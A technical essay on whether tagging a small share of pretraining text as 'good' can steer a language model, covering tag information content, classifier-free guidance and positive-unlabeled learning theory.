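# Can a Small Share of Value-Tagged Text Steer a Language Model Trained Mostly on Untagged Text?

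## What is being proposed when a small share of training text is tagged?

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on tagged text. A tag is a token or short string attached to a piece of text to record a judgement of it, such as good, harmful or true. The model learns from the start to predict text given its tag, so a user can later supply a tag to get text of that kind. Most experiments with the method have used a fully tagged corpus, which is feasible when a program can judge the text. The harder case is when a program can't, and people can tag only a small share of it.

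Pretraining itself is the first and by far the largest stage in making a language model. A neural network reads an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a text x₁, …, xₙ as a product of such predictions:

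p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training increases the logarithm of this quantity over the whole corpus. To generate text, the model samples a token from its predictions, appends it, and repeats.

The formula doesn't refer to accuracy or decency. A false claim about vaccines counts as much as a true one, and a model that put too little probability on insults would do badly at predicting a corpus that contains them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things that models imitate for this reason. They add that a model given clumsy code to continue will probably continue it clumsily, even if the user wanted good code, because clumsy code tends to follow clumsy code in the corpus.

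Developers mostly deal with this after pretraining, by training the model further on chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers. Korbak and colleagues object that large models are slow to forget what they have learned, and argue for including such judgements in pretraining.

We call text good if it meets the standard a tag stands for, and bad if it doesn't, whether or not anyone has tagged it. Nobody has judged the untagged text, and it may be good or bad.

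### Four uses of a judgement

Dropping documents known to be bad, the obvious approach, quickly shrinks a corpus as the filter gets stricter. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2 left 85% of C4, a large web corpus, while a threshold of 0.1 left 57% and 0.05 left only 22%. Korbak and colleagues add that good training text is already scarce, and that a less varied corpus can make a model less robust and amplify social biases.

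A developer can instead keep the bad text and reweight it. Reward-weighted regression, one method that Korbak and colleagues tested, multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β sets how much the score matters. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0 and a certainly toxic one scores −1. With β = 0.5, the toxic sentence gets e⁻², or about 14%, of the harmless sentence's weight, so the model still learns to imitate it, but less strongly. Unlikelihood training, another method in the same comparison, trains the model to lower the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.

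Conditioning on a tag keeps every document at full weight and puts the judgement of it in the input, so the model learns p(x | tag). *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the preceding words, and a few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt can tip it into writing like Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to guess. The appeal of using "good" and "bad" as tags instead is that the model can learn vocabulary and facts from bad text without treating it as the kind of text to produce on request.

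The last use is to write new documents whose content expresses the judgement, so that no mark is needed. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses a request, and then those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI systems. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AI behaved better, and the improvement persisted through later training.

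Developers can combine these uses, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. Maini and colleagues filtered the corpus, rewrote parts of it, added the new documents and inserted a harmfulness tag, all for one model.

### From control codes to "good" and "bad"

Conditioning text on a stated attribute is older than today's large models, but CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, did it at scale. Every training sequence began with a control code naming the kind of source it came from, such as Wikipedia, books or product reviews, and some sequences had further codes for web addresses or review ratings. In samples printed by Keskar and colleagues, the model continued the words "A knife" with a scene that included a scream when given the horror code, and wrote that the knife did its job well when given the reviews code.

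These codes required no extra labeling, because any page collected from the web comes with an address. But they only describe a page's source or topic, and a corpus doesn't come with a record of which pages are honest or kind.

Korbak and colleagues tagged text with a judgement instead of a description. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, which then got a "good" token in front if its score cleared a threshold and a "bad" token if it didn't. When the trained model was used, it was given a "good" token and generated text from there. The standards were modest and could be checked by a program (offensive language, personal information, Python style rules), and the models were small, at 124 million parameters. In these tests, the method cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten.

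*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that puts plain-English notes, such as "This is a non-toxic post", in front of some of the training samples. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) compares the practice to film ratings and to the content warnings on fan-fiction sites, which let readers choose what they want without anyone removing the rest.

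More recent work has moved towards using many tags at once. Castillo and colleagues point out that a hand-picked set commits the developer in advance, because pretraining has to start again if some other quality turns out to matter. Their larger model therefore uses 844 features, which are derived automatically for each stretch of text from another model's internal activity. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing tags too early, but it depends on labels being easy to produce.

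### The hopeful case and the price of labels

The most enthusiastic reading of this work is a forum essay by Roger Dearnaley (2025), *The Best Way to Align an LLM*. It proposes pretraining a model on a great many clearly marked examples of good behaviour and then prompting for that behaviour. Dearnaley contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a rater scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the model tends to learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Training a model to predict text involves no search for such mistakes. If 99% of the training text shows good behaviour and 1% shows bad, a capable model should behave in roughly those proportions, and Dearnaley thinks engineers could build something dependable from that, for example by having several models check one another. If the text is labelled, the model learns both kinds of behaviour and can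 tell them apart, and the label selects which one it produces. On this view, a central part of AI alignment, getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended, becomes a matter of curating a dataset.

The contrast with reinforcement learning is fair, but the point about proportions also counts against the proposal. A model that reproduces the mixture it trained on will also reproduce the untagged mixture whenever nobody supplies a tag. What it writes after a tag will resemble the text that taggers marked, including text they marked by mistake. Dearnaley grants that situations unlike anything in the training set remain difficult, and that curating so large a dataset is a big practical problem. The method also needs many marked examples.

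A reader raised this last point with Korbak in 2023, in a comment on an online summary of the paper. The reader wrote that most attributes one would want to condition on are not trivial to infer, so labels for them are scarce or expensive, and asked how the benefit grows with the amount of labelled data. Korbak recommended a trained reward model rather than a fixed stock of labels. A reward model is trained on a limited set of human judgements and then scores new text. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings already need one, so obtaining it costs the same, though it is used far more often in pretraining. The paper argues that scoring text this way takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the reward model can be much smaller than the model being trained.

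This forecast has held up well, and labels for properties such as quality and safety are no longer scarce. Maini and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released small models that label documents on 18 properties, including quality and safety, along with more than three billion annotations.

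A classifier is less useful for attributes that are hard to infer, which are the ones in question here. It applies the judgement of whoever labelled its examples to new text. If no available judge can reliably tell, for example, whether advice was wise or an account of a private meeting is true, running the classifier over the whole corpus spreads its errors throughout.

A reward model is useful because it generalises from a few thousand judgements to text that nobody has judged. Language models also generalise rather well, so one could instead skip the reward model, attach the judgements to the corpus as tags, and rely on pretraining to extend them to the untagged text. Whether this can work depends as much on the amounts of tagged and untagged text as on the model.

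### A corpus with 6,000 tags

Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 300,000 are good. Taggers mark 6,000 of the good ones and never mark a bad one.

| | Tagged good | Untagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good documents | 6,000 | 294,000 | 300,000 |
| Bad documents | 0 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| All documents | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

The class prior, π, is the fraction of all documents that are good, here 0.3. The propensity is the probability that a good document receives a tag. If it is the same for every good document, it is called c, here 6,000 / 300,000 = 0.02. The tagged share, the fraction of all documents that carry a tag, is π × c = 0.006, or 0.6%.

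With these numbers, the developer can't use the judgements in some of the simpler ways. Nobody has identified any bad documents, so there is nothing to drop, unless the developer drops everything untagged and trains on only 6,000 documents. For the tagged documents to make up half of the training signal, each would have to count about 166 times as much as an untagged one, which is an extreme reweighting. The developer could use the 6,000 as patterns for writing new documents, but then most of the effect would come from the new documents. Conditioning leaves the other 994,000 documents unchanged.

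The weakness of tagging so few documents is that the absence of a tag carries almost no information. Of the 994,000 untagged documents, 29.6% are good, compared with 30% of the whole corpus. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, every sentence was tagged either "good" or "bad", so a model could learn "good" by contrast with "bad".

Prabhumoye and colleagues left about 65% of their samples untagged in one version of their method and about 79% in another, but this only slightly resembles the sparse case. They had toxicity scores for the entire corpus and withheld tags on purpose, to help the model generalise. In the version with plain-English notes, they tagged nine out of ten samples at the clean end of the scale, a propensity of 0.9 compared with 0.02 in the example, and nine out of ten of the toxic ones. Korbak and colleagues mention follow-up work at Google that got good results on toxicity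 with control tokens on only a fraction of the data. That is encouraging, but here too the target was toxicity, which a program can score.

### What "steer" could mean

In the most modest sense, steering means that a user who supplies the "good" tag gets better text than they would without it. The model's behaviour without the tag need not change. In the example, it could still produce bad documents seven times out of ten. A company could hide this from its customers by adding the tag to every request, though anyone with a copy of the model could leave it off.

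A stronger claim is that tags change the model's default behavior, meaning what it does without any particular request. *Alignment Pretraining* reports this kind of change, but there the developers changed which documents the model read. Tagging 6,000 documents out of a million leaves the text of every document unchanged, so it is less clear why the default should change.

In practice, a change that strengthens one effect may not strengthen the other. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the point at which a package of safety measures entered pretraining. Starting at the beginning made models easier to steer towards safe text when the generation procedure searched for it. Under ordinary generation, the most robust models were often those for which the measures began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining.

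Finally, steering could mean changing what the model believes, meaning the probability it gives to a claim about the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most sources as claims somebody made, and reserving factual wording for measurements, computations and proofs, along with hypotheses for the model to assess. Few documents would qualify for the factual wording, and a classifier's guess cannot replace a proof. To steer a model in this sense, the tags would have to change the probability it gives to claims that nobody has verified. A model could write careful, well-sourced prose whenever it received a "true" tag without any change in those probabilities.

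## How does a tag change what a model writes?

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a tag at the front of a document can affect every prediction that follows.

### What the tag replaces

An untagged prompt leaves open what kind of text should follow. If the corpus contains good and bad text, an accurate prediction for the next word w is an average over the two:

p(w | context) = p(w | context, good) · p(good | context) + p(w | context, bad) · p(bad | context)

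Castillo and colleagues write the same formula for an example corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The network doesn't have to store the formula's terms separately, but its predictions must be the same as if it did.

Suppose the opening of an article about a new drug gives no hint of the article's quality, so the probability that the text is good is still the corpus average of 0.3. If the word "preliminary" comes next with probability 0.20 in good text and 0.02 in bad text, the model should give it a probability of 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074. If that word is sampled, the probability that the article is good rises to 0.06 / 0.074, or 81%, which makes later words typical of good text more likely. Each article therefore tends to become consistently good or consistently bad, and over many articles about three in ten are good.

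A tag replaces the model's estimate, from context, of how likely the text is to be good. In the running example, taggers never marked a bad document, so after a tag that probability is 1, whatever the opening suggests. The second term of the sum is then zero, and "preliminary" has its full probability of 0.20. In effect, the model has learned a separate mode that only the tag switches on.

The tag specifies only the kind of text to write, not how good text would continue a given prompt. If the prompt is a page of insults and hardly any good document in the corpus begins that way, the model has to extrapolate from good documents that begin differently.

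### The classifier inside a conditional model

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a document given a tag to the probability of a tag given the document:

p(tag | x) = p(x | tag) · p(tag) / p(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(x | tag) − log p(x) = log p(tag | x) − log p(tag)

The left side is the change in a document's log-probability when a tag precedes it. The right side compares this document's chance of carrying a tag with the average document's chance. Anyone who has a good conditional model can therefore use it as a classifier: run the document through once with the tag and once without, and subtract. (Strictly, the run without a tag gives the probability among untagged documents and not in the whole corpus. At a tagged share of 0.6% the two are nearly the same.)

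In the running example, 2% of good documents carry a tag, compared with 0.6% of all documents. Conditioning on the tag therefore makes each good document 0.02 / 0.006 = 3.33 times as probable and gives each bad document probability zero. This ratio is 1/π. It doesn't depend on how many good documents are tagged, provided each is equally likely to get a tag, because tagging twice as many would double both percentages. A perfectly trained model would therefore respond as strongly to sparse tags as to plentiful ones, but sparse tags make it hard to get close to perfect training.

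Because of this equivalence, theory about classifiers also applies to language models, though it is better at showing what tags can't do than what they can. If the available tags can't teach any classifier to recognise tagged text, they can't teach a conditional model either, since one could extract the classifier from the model. But tags that can teach a classifier may still fail to teach a conditional model. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, warn that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule needn't yield a good classifier, and that all guarantees disappear when the model doesn't fit the data exactly, which no language model does. They cite earlier work in which classifiers trained directly did better even when the generative model had exactly the right form.

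### How much the tags are worth in training

A network learns to use a tag only if doing so improves its predictions. Castillo and colleagues prove that the improvement is at most the mutual information between the tag and the text that follows, given the text that came before. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. A predictor improves by one bit on a document when it doubles the probability it gives to that document.

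Suppose first that goodness can be read off the text, so that a careful reader could always tell. If every document carries a "good" or "bad" tag, the tag reveals exactly which of the two it is. The uncertainty it removes is the binary entropy h(0.3), where

h(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

and this comes to 0.88 bits per document.

For the sparse tags it is easier to ask how much the text reveals about the tag, which is the same quantity. Let S stand for whether a document has a tag. Before anyone reads the document, the uncertainty about S is H(S) = h(0.006) = 0.0529 bits. Reading it removes all doubt if the document is bad, because bad documents never have tags. If it is good, which happens 30% of the time, there is still a 2% chance of a tag, so h(0.02) = 0.1414 bits remain. The mutual information is

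H(S) − 0.3 · h(0.02) = 0.0529 − 0.0424 = 0.0105 bits per document

which is about 84 times less than with full tagging. Splitting up the totals for a million documents makes the loss easier to locate.

| Source of information | Every document tagged | 6,000 good documents tagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good" tags, 1.74 bits each | 521,000 bits | 10,400 bits |
| "Bad" tags, 0.51 bits each | 360,000 bits | none |
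| Absence of a tag, 0.00006 bits each | none | 61 bits |
| Total | 881,000 bits | 10,500 bits |

Each "good" tag provides the same amount of information under both schemes, but the sparse scheme has one-fiftieth as many of them and no substitute for the "bad" tags. Its 994,000 untagged documents contribute 61 bits in total.

These savings are small compared with everything else a network has to learn. Suppose a model needs 1,500 bits to predict a 500-token document, or three bits per token. Using the tag correctly would cut that by 1.74 bits on a tagged document and by 0.0105 bits on the average document. Most of the saving comes early in a document, because the text itself usually shows what kind it is within a few paragraphs.

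Castillo and colleagues spliced together passages from different documents during training, so that the earlier text would help less in predicting the next words and the conditioning signal would help more. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing raised steerability at the strongest setting by 12.2% with no change in fluency. That gain is modest, and splicing seemed to make steering worse in ordinary models without the separate input channel. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that a more informative signal gives better control.

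The 0.0105-bit average is also an upper limit. If a reader can only sometimes tell good text from bad, the tags carry less information, and if tagged documents read just like the rest, the mutual information is zero and the tag has no effect. The model could still learn from the tag despite the low average, because the saving is concentrated in 6,000 documents that all begin with the same unusual token. The total of 10,500 bits would be ample for linking that token to a distinction the model had already learned, but very little for teaching it a subtle distinction from scratch.

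### Why the default hardly moves

With no tag in the prompt, the best prediction matches the untagged documents. Of these, 29.6% are good, down from the original 30%, so a perfectly trained model would write very slightly worse text by default.

Tagging more good documents would lower the default further. If taggers mark good documents with propensity c, the good share of the untagged text is π(1 − c) / (1 − πc). This share would fall to 17.6% if they marked half of the good documents, and to zero if they marked all of them. Tagging bad documents would raise the default, but 6,000 such tags would raise it only to 30.2%.

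Having the model instead predict its own tag and then follow it doesn't help, because a tag predicted from the context adds no information to the context. Castillo and colleagues make the same point about their own model, which predicts its conditioning features as it writes. They note that this doesn't improve its predictions, although users can still adjust the features. In the running example, a model that had learned to produce tags as well as text would begin 0.6% of its documents with a tag, and its overall output would again be exactly 30% good.

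*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers trained small models on artificial sentences from 32 possible grammars. Five two-way choices determined each sentence's grammar, and labels in front of half the training sentences disclosed one, three or all five of those choices. The labels were assigned at random, so the unlabelled half had the same mix of grammars as the whole. When tested without labels, the models predicted as well as a model trained without any. They predicted substantially better only when given the labels.

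Their other measurements show that an unchanged average can hide a change in behaviour. When Higuchi and colleagues gave the models the first five tokens of a sentence and no label, the model trained without labels finished it grammatically 81% of the time, and the one trained with all five labels never did. With ten tokens the figures were 83% and 74%, and with 25 tokens there was no gap. Their explanation is that a model given no label has to infer the grammar and then write in it, and that training with labels improves the second step at the expense of the first. The test is hard with short prompts, since even the model trained without labels scored zero from a single token, and labelling half the corpus is a much bigger intervention than tagging 0.6% of it. Still, where tagging changed the default behaviour here, it made the model worse at working out what it was reading, which doesn't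 help a developer who wants better behaviour from untagged prompts.

### Strengthening a weak tag

If training leaves the tag with only a weak effect, a developer can exaggerate it at the time of writing. Ho and Salimans introduced the method, called classifier-free guidance, for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models, with a prompt in the role of the tag. The aim is to sample documents in proportion to

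p(x) · (p(x | tag) / p(x))^γ

where γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Above 1, the model overshoots in the direction that the tag indicates. By Bayes' rule the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(tag | x), so guidance multiplies the default probability of each document by the implicit classifier's verdict, raised to the power γ.

Suppose a model has learned very little from sparse tags, so that 40% of its documents are good with the tag and 30% are good without it. Good documents as a group are then 4/3 as likely with the tag as without it, and bad ones are 6/7 as likely. If the same ratio held for every document in each group, guidance would have the following effect.

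| Strength γ | Good share of output |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 97% |

In this idealised case, guidance almost entirely makes up for the weak training. Real models don't meet the assumption, because the ratio also reflects error and anything else that distinguishes the tagged documents, including the taggers' habits. If training leaves a word 10% too probable after the tag, guidance at γ = 10 makes its weight 2.6 times too large.

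Nor does the procedure sample exactly from the formula. A language model applies the ratio one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each step, with no regard for where a choice will lead, so the result for whole documents is only approximate. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews similar findings for diffusion models. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampled distribution differed from the intended one at every positive strength, though only a little at a strength of 1. (Researchers count strength in different ways. Ho and Salimans' w is γ − 1.)

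Guidance also makes the output less varied. According to *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), it pushes samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, so borderline cases disappear and the most typical ones become more common. In Ho and Salimans' experiments on small images, a standard measure of distance from the real image distribution rose from its best value of 1.55 at w = 0.1 to 26.2 at w = 4. Over the same range, a score for how recognisable each image was rose from 66 to 260. This suggests that guidance towards a "good" tag would produce text that is unmistakably good, but mostly in the same obvious way.

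Sanchez and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7, so the model chose among fewer plausible words. On a set of programming problems, their smallest code model solved 11.0% at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With a hundred attempts per problem, even slight guidance lowered the success rate, because the model could no longer reach some solutions that had been rare. Stronger guidance worked for chat instructions. At γ = 3, human raters preferred the guided response 75% of the time for how well it followed a style instruction, and its relevance to the user's question did not decline until γ reached 4.

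Strong guidance can make text much less fluent. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested guidance on language models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Weak guidance provided most of the benefit. On a task that required five given keywords, success rose from 32% without guidance to 65% at a strength of 0.5, and was 60% at a strength of 4. Text was also most fluent at 0.5, while at 4 its perplexity, a measure of how improbable another model finds the text, was between 3.6 and 11.2 times the minimum. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) reports that models working with discrete tokens produced nonsense or repetitive text at strengths of 10 and above. That guidance contrasted a model with a weakened copy of itself, so the numbers don't apply directly here. The suggested cause does apply, which is that raising a ratio to a high power amplifies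 whatever peaks the model already has. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) describes an attempt to ease the trade-off by learning how strong the guidance should be at each step.

All these experiments used prompts or labels that the models already handled well. A tag learned from few examples would need more guidance, and its ratio would contain more error for the guidance to amplify. I therefore expect guidance to help a tag that works moderately well but do little for one that barely works.

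A sharper contrast would help. Sanchez and colleagues also tried replacing the default in the formula with a prompt for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model moves away from that behaviour specifically. A developer with a fully tagged corpus could contrast "good" with "bad" in this way, but the sparse tags include no "bad" tag, so the only available contrast is the default, which is itself 30% good.

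### Training with and without the tag

Guidance needs two accurate predictions for every token, one with the tag and one without, which roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues argue that language models can make both without special training, since one can leave out the prompt. That is reasonable for prompts, because models see plenty of text without them, but it fails for a tag that preceded every training document.

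A model trained only on tagged text can perform worse when the tag is missing. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with the web address in front of every document and then tested it without addresses. It averaged 50.3 on ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on plain text. Leaving the address off 10% of the documents raised the average to 56.4, and saving the plain text for the end of training raised it slightly more. Korbak and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem, so they left 1% of their sentences untagged. They found that this slightly improved the model's general abilities, with a negligible increase in unwanted output.

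Ho and Salimans train one network to make both predictions by deleting the label from a random selection of training examples. Deleting 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and deleting half was consistently worse. In a sparsely tagged corpus, the tagged examples are the scarce ones. In the running example, 99.4% of documents have no tag, so the network has enough text to learn to predict without one, and a developer has no reason to delete any of the 6,000 tags.

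## What can be learned when only good text is tagged?

The 6,000 tags in the running example all mark good documents, and the other 994,000 documents may be good or bad. Using such data to learn to tell the two classes apart is called positive-unlabeled learning. The problem is common outside language modelling. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Someone with no diagnosis of diabetes may well have it. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A biologist can't easily list the proteins that aren't involved, except by naming every protein outside the database, and some of those belong in it.

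Most of the theory is about classifiers, but it is also relevant to tagged language models, because each one contains a classifier for its own tag.

### From "tagged" to "good"

Elkan and Noto assume that every good document has the same chance c of getting a tag, whatever it contains. Then

P(tagged | x) = P(good | x) · P(tagged | good, x) = c · P(good | x)

Only good documents get tags. If every good document has the same probability c of being tagged, then the probability that any document is tagged is c times the probability that it is good. A developer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict which documents carry a tag, and divide its output by c to get the probability that a document is good.

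In the running example c is 0.02, so a document that is certainly good scores 0.02, and one with an even chance of being good scores 0.01. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the developer would conclude that the corpus contains no good text. But all the scores are too small by the same factor of 50, so the ranking is right. The developer can therefore pick out the most promising tenth of the corpus without knowing c, but needs to know c to decide whether a particular document is more likely good than bad.

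Elkan and Noto describe a second method, which enters every untagged document into the training set twice, once as a good document with weight w and once as a bad one with weight 1 − w, where w is the probability that the document is good given that it has no tag. If a document has an even chance of being good before the missing tag is considered, w is 49.5%, because a missing tag is very weak evidence that a document is bad.

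They tested both methods on 2,453 records from a specialised protein database and 4,906 from a general one, 348 of which belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained on all the true labels got 96.0% right, compared with 95.0% for dividing by c and 95.7% for weighting. These are good results, but about 88% of the relevant proteins were labelled, compared with 2% of the good documents in the running example. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) builds on the weighting method and also relabels as positive any example that the classifier is very confident about.

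This argument holds only if every good text is equally likely to be tagged. If taggers favour some kinds of good text, dividing by a single c no longer gives the right probabilities.

### Counting mistakes on bad text that nobody has marked

The other main approach works with the classifier's risk, meaning its average loss. Write ℓ(f, +1) for the loss of classifier f on a document if the document is good, and ℓ(f, −1) for its loss if the document is bad. Then

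risk = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

where E_P is an average over good documents and E_N an average over bad ones. The tagged documents provide an estimate of E_P, but nothing provides E_N directly. However, the corpus is a mixture of good and bad text, so an average over the whole of it, E_U, satisfies

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

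risk = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)]

In words, the developer treats the whole corpus as bad and then subtracts the part of the loss that comes from good documents. *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) derived this formula for losses in which ℓ(f, +1) and ℓ(f, −1) always sum to one. It also showed that using the hinge loss in that version of the formula adds an unwanted penalty. In one test on handwritten digits, with 90% positive examples, the hinge-loss classifier labeled every digit positive. The general formula comes from the same researchers' *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015).

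For a classifier chosen in advance, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over random samples. But training selects for a low estimate, and training a flexible network can produce a classifier whose estimate is far too low. Suppose each mistake counts as a loss of 1, and compare a sensible classifier with one that has memorised the 6,000 tagged documents and calls everything else bad.

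| | Sensible | Memorising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged documents it calls bad | 10% | 0% |
| Share of the whole corpus it calls good | 35% | 0.6% |
| Unbiased estimate of its error rate | 3 + 35 − 27 = 11% | 0 + 0.6 − 30 = −29.4% |
| Non-negative estimate | 11% | 0% |
| True error rate | 11% | 29.4% |

The formula works well for the sensible classifier, splitting the 11% into 3 points for good documents it misses and 8 points for bad ones it accepts, even though nobody has marked any bad documents. The formula gives an impossible negative error rate for the memorising classifier, because it subtracts the loss for 300,000 good documents when the classifier recognises only 6,000 of them. If the loss has no upper limit, like the logarithmic loss that language models use, the estimate can fall without limit as the network grows more confident about the tagged documents.

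Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, pointed out that the part of the formula standing in for bad text can't really be negative, and replaced it with

max{0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)]}

This alone doesn't discourage memorising, which still scores 0% against the sensible classifier's 11%. Much of the protection against memorising comes from the training procedure. Whenever the quantity falls below zero (or a small tolerance) on a batch of examples, the procedure takes a step in the opposite direction, which pushes the network back from memorising.

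Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. That is about one label for every 300 even digits, which is sparser than the running example. With the unbiased risk, the network did well on new digits at first and then got worse. With the non-negative risk, it ended up better than a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. On newsgroup posts, the one text dataset they used, the method only matched ordinary training that used about 400 labelled negatives, and roughly a fifth of the positive posts were labelled. Digits also have ten well-defined shapes, unlike good writing. The same two risks remain the starting point for new methods such as the one in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026).

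Computing either risk requires a value for π, and a bad guess can make the classifier worse. du Plessis and colleagues calculated that a classifier trained with the guess π̂ behaves as if the class prior were (2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1). In the running example, where π is 0.3, a guess of 0.4 acts like a prior of 0.42, and a guess of 0.2 acts like a prior of 0.125. At a guess of 0.15 or below, the classifier labels everything bad. Kiryo and colleagues tried guesses up to 20% too low or too high, and also found that guessing low did more harm.

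### How much of the corpus is good?

A developer can't work out π from the tags alone. The tagged share, 0.6%, is the product of π and c, so it could be small because good text is rare or because very little of it was tagged.

The text doesn't determine π and c either, as Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*. Suppose that a random 100,000 of the 300,000 apparently good documents were bad but read just like the others, and that taggers somehow knew not to tag them. Then π would be 0.2 and c would be 0.03. The tagged documents and the whole corpus would look the same as before, so no method could tell the two situations apart with any amount of data.

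The data do determine the largest value π could have. If some kind of text makes up 1% of the tagged documents and 0.4% of the corpus, then at most 40% of the corpus can be good, because otherwise the good documents would contain more of that text than the whole corpus does. Every kind of text sets a limit in this way, and the lowest of these limits is the largest possible π.

Taking the maximum as the true value requires a further assumption. The weakest of the four that Bekker and Davis list is irreducibility, which means that no portion of the bad text is distributed exactly like the good text. This holds if, for example, some kind of good text never resembles bad text. Every document of that kind is good, so the fraction of them with a tag is c, which gives π. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) stresses that such conditions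 concern the hidden classes, so one can't test them directly on the observed data. Showing from a finite sample that bad text never occurs in some region is especially hard.

When no text is certainly good, the usual methods overestimate π. If even the most convincing documents have only a 75% chance of being good, they estimate π as 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c, the classifier's average score on held-out tagged documents, is more fragile because it equals c only if every one of those documents is unmistakably good. If good documents look 80% certain to be good on average, the estimate is 0.016 instead of 0.02, and the developer would infer that 37.5% of the corpus is good. Kiryo and colleagues call the underlying assumption unrealistic.

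Whether good and bad text overlap depends on how they are told apart. If a document's words fully determine whether it is good, then every document is certainly good or certainly bad, and the two never overlap. But they do overlap for any classifier, because a classifier learns patterns instead of memorising every possible document, and a false account of a private meeting can share all its patterns with a true one.

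If judges can assess any document, they could estimate π more directly by judging 1,000 documents drawn at random. The estimate would be within about three percentage points of the true value 19 times out of 20. For judges with narrower expertise, Zhu and colleagues suggest fully labeling one part of the corpus. Those labels can limit how certain the classifier should be there, which reduces the overestimate. Both methods require someone to judge documents that aren't already known to be good, so the data are no longer purely positive and unlabeled.

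### What the untagged text is worth

Auditing 1,000 random documents would also add about 700 bad examples to a collection that has none. The untagged text may already be far more useful than those examples.

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared the two sources of information. They derived upper bounds on how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best classifier of the same type. Let n₊ be the number of labelled good documents, n₋ the number of labelled bad ones and n_u the number of unlabelled ones. Apart from a factor that both bounds share, they are

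- with labelled good and bad documents: π/√n₊ + (1 − π)/√n₋
- with labelled good and unlabelled documents: 2π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u

The good documents count twice in the second bound because they have two jobs: measuring mistakes on good text, and subtracting good text from the corpus. Taking π/√n₊ from both sides, the unlabelled text gives the tighter bound when

π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋

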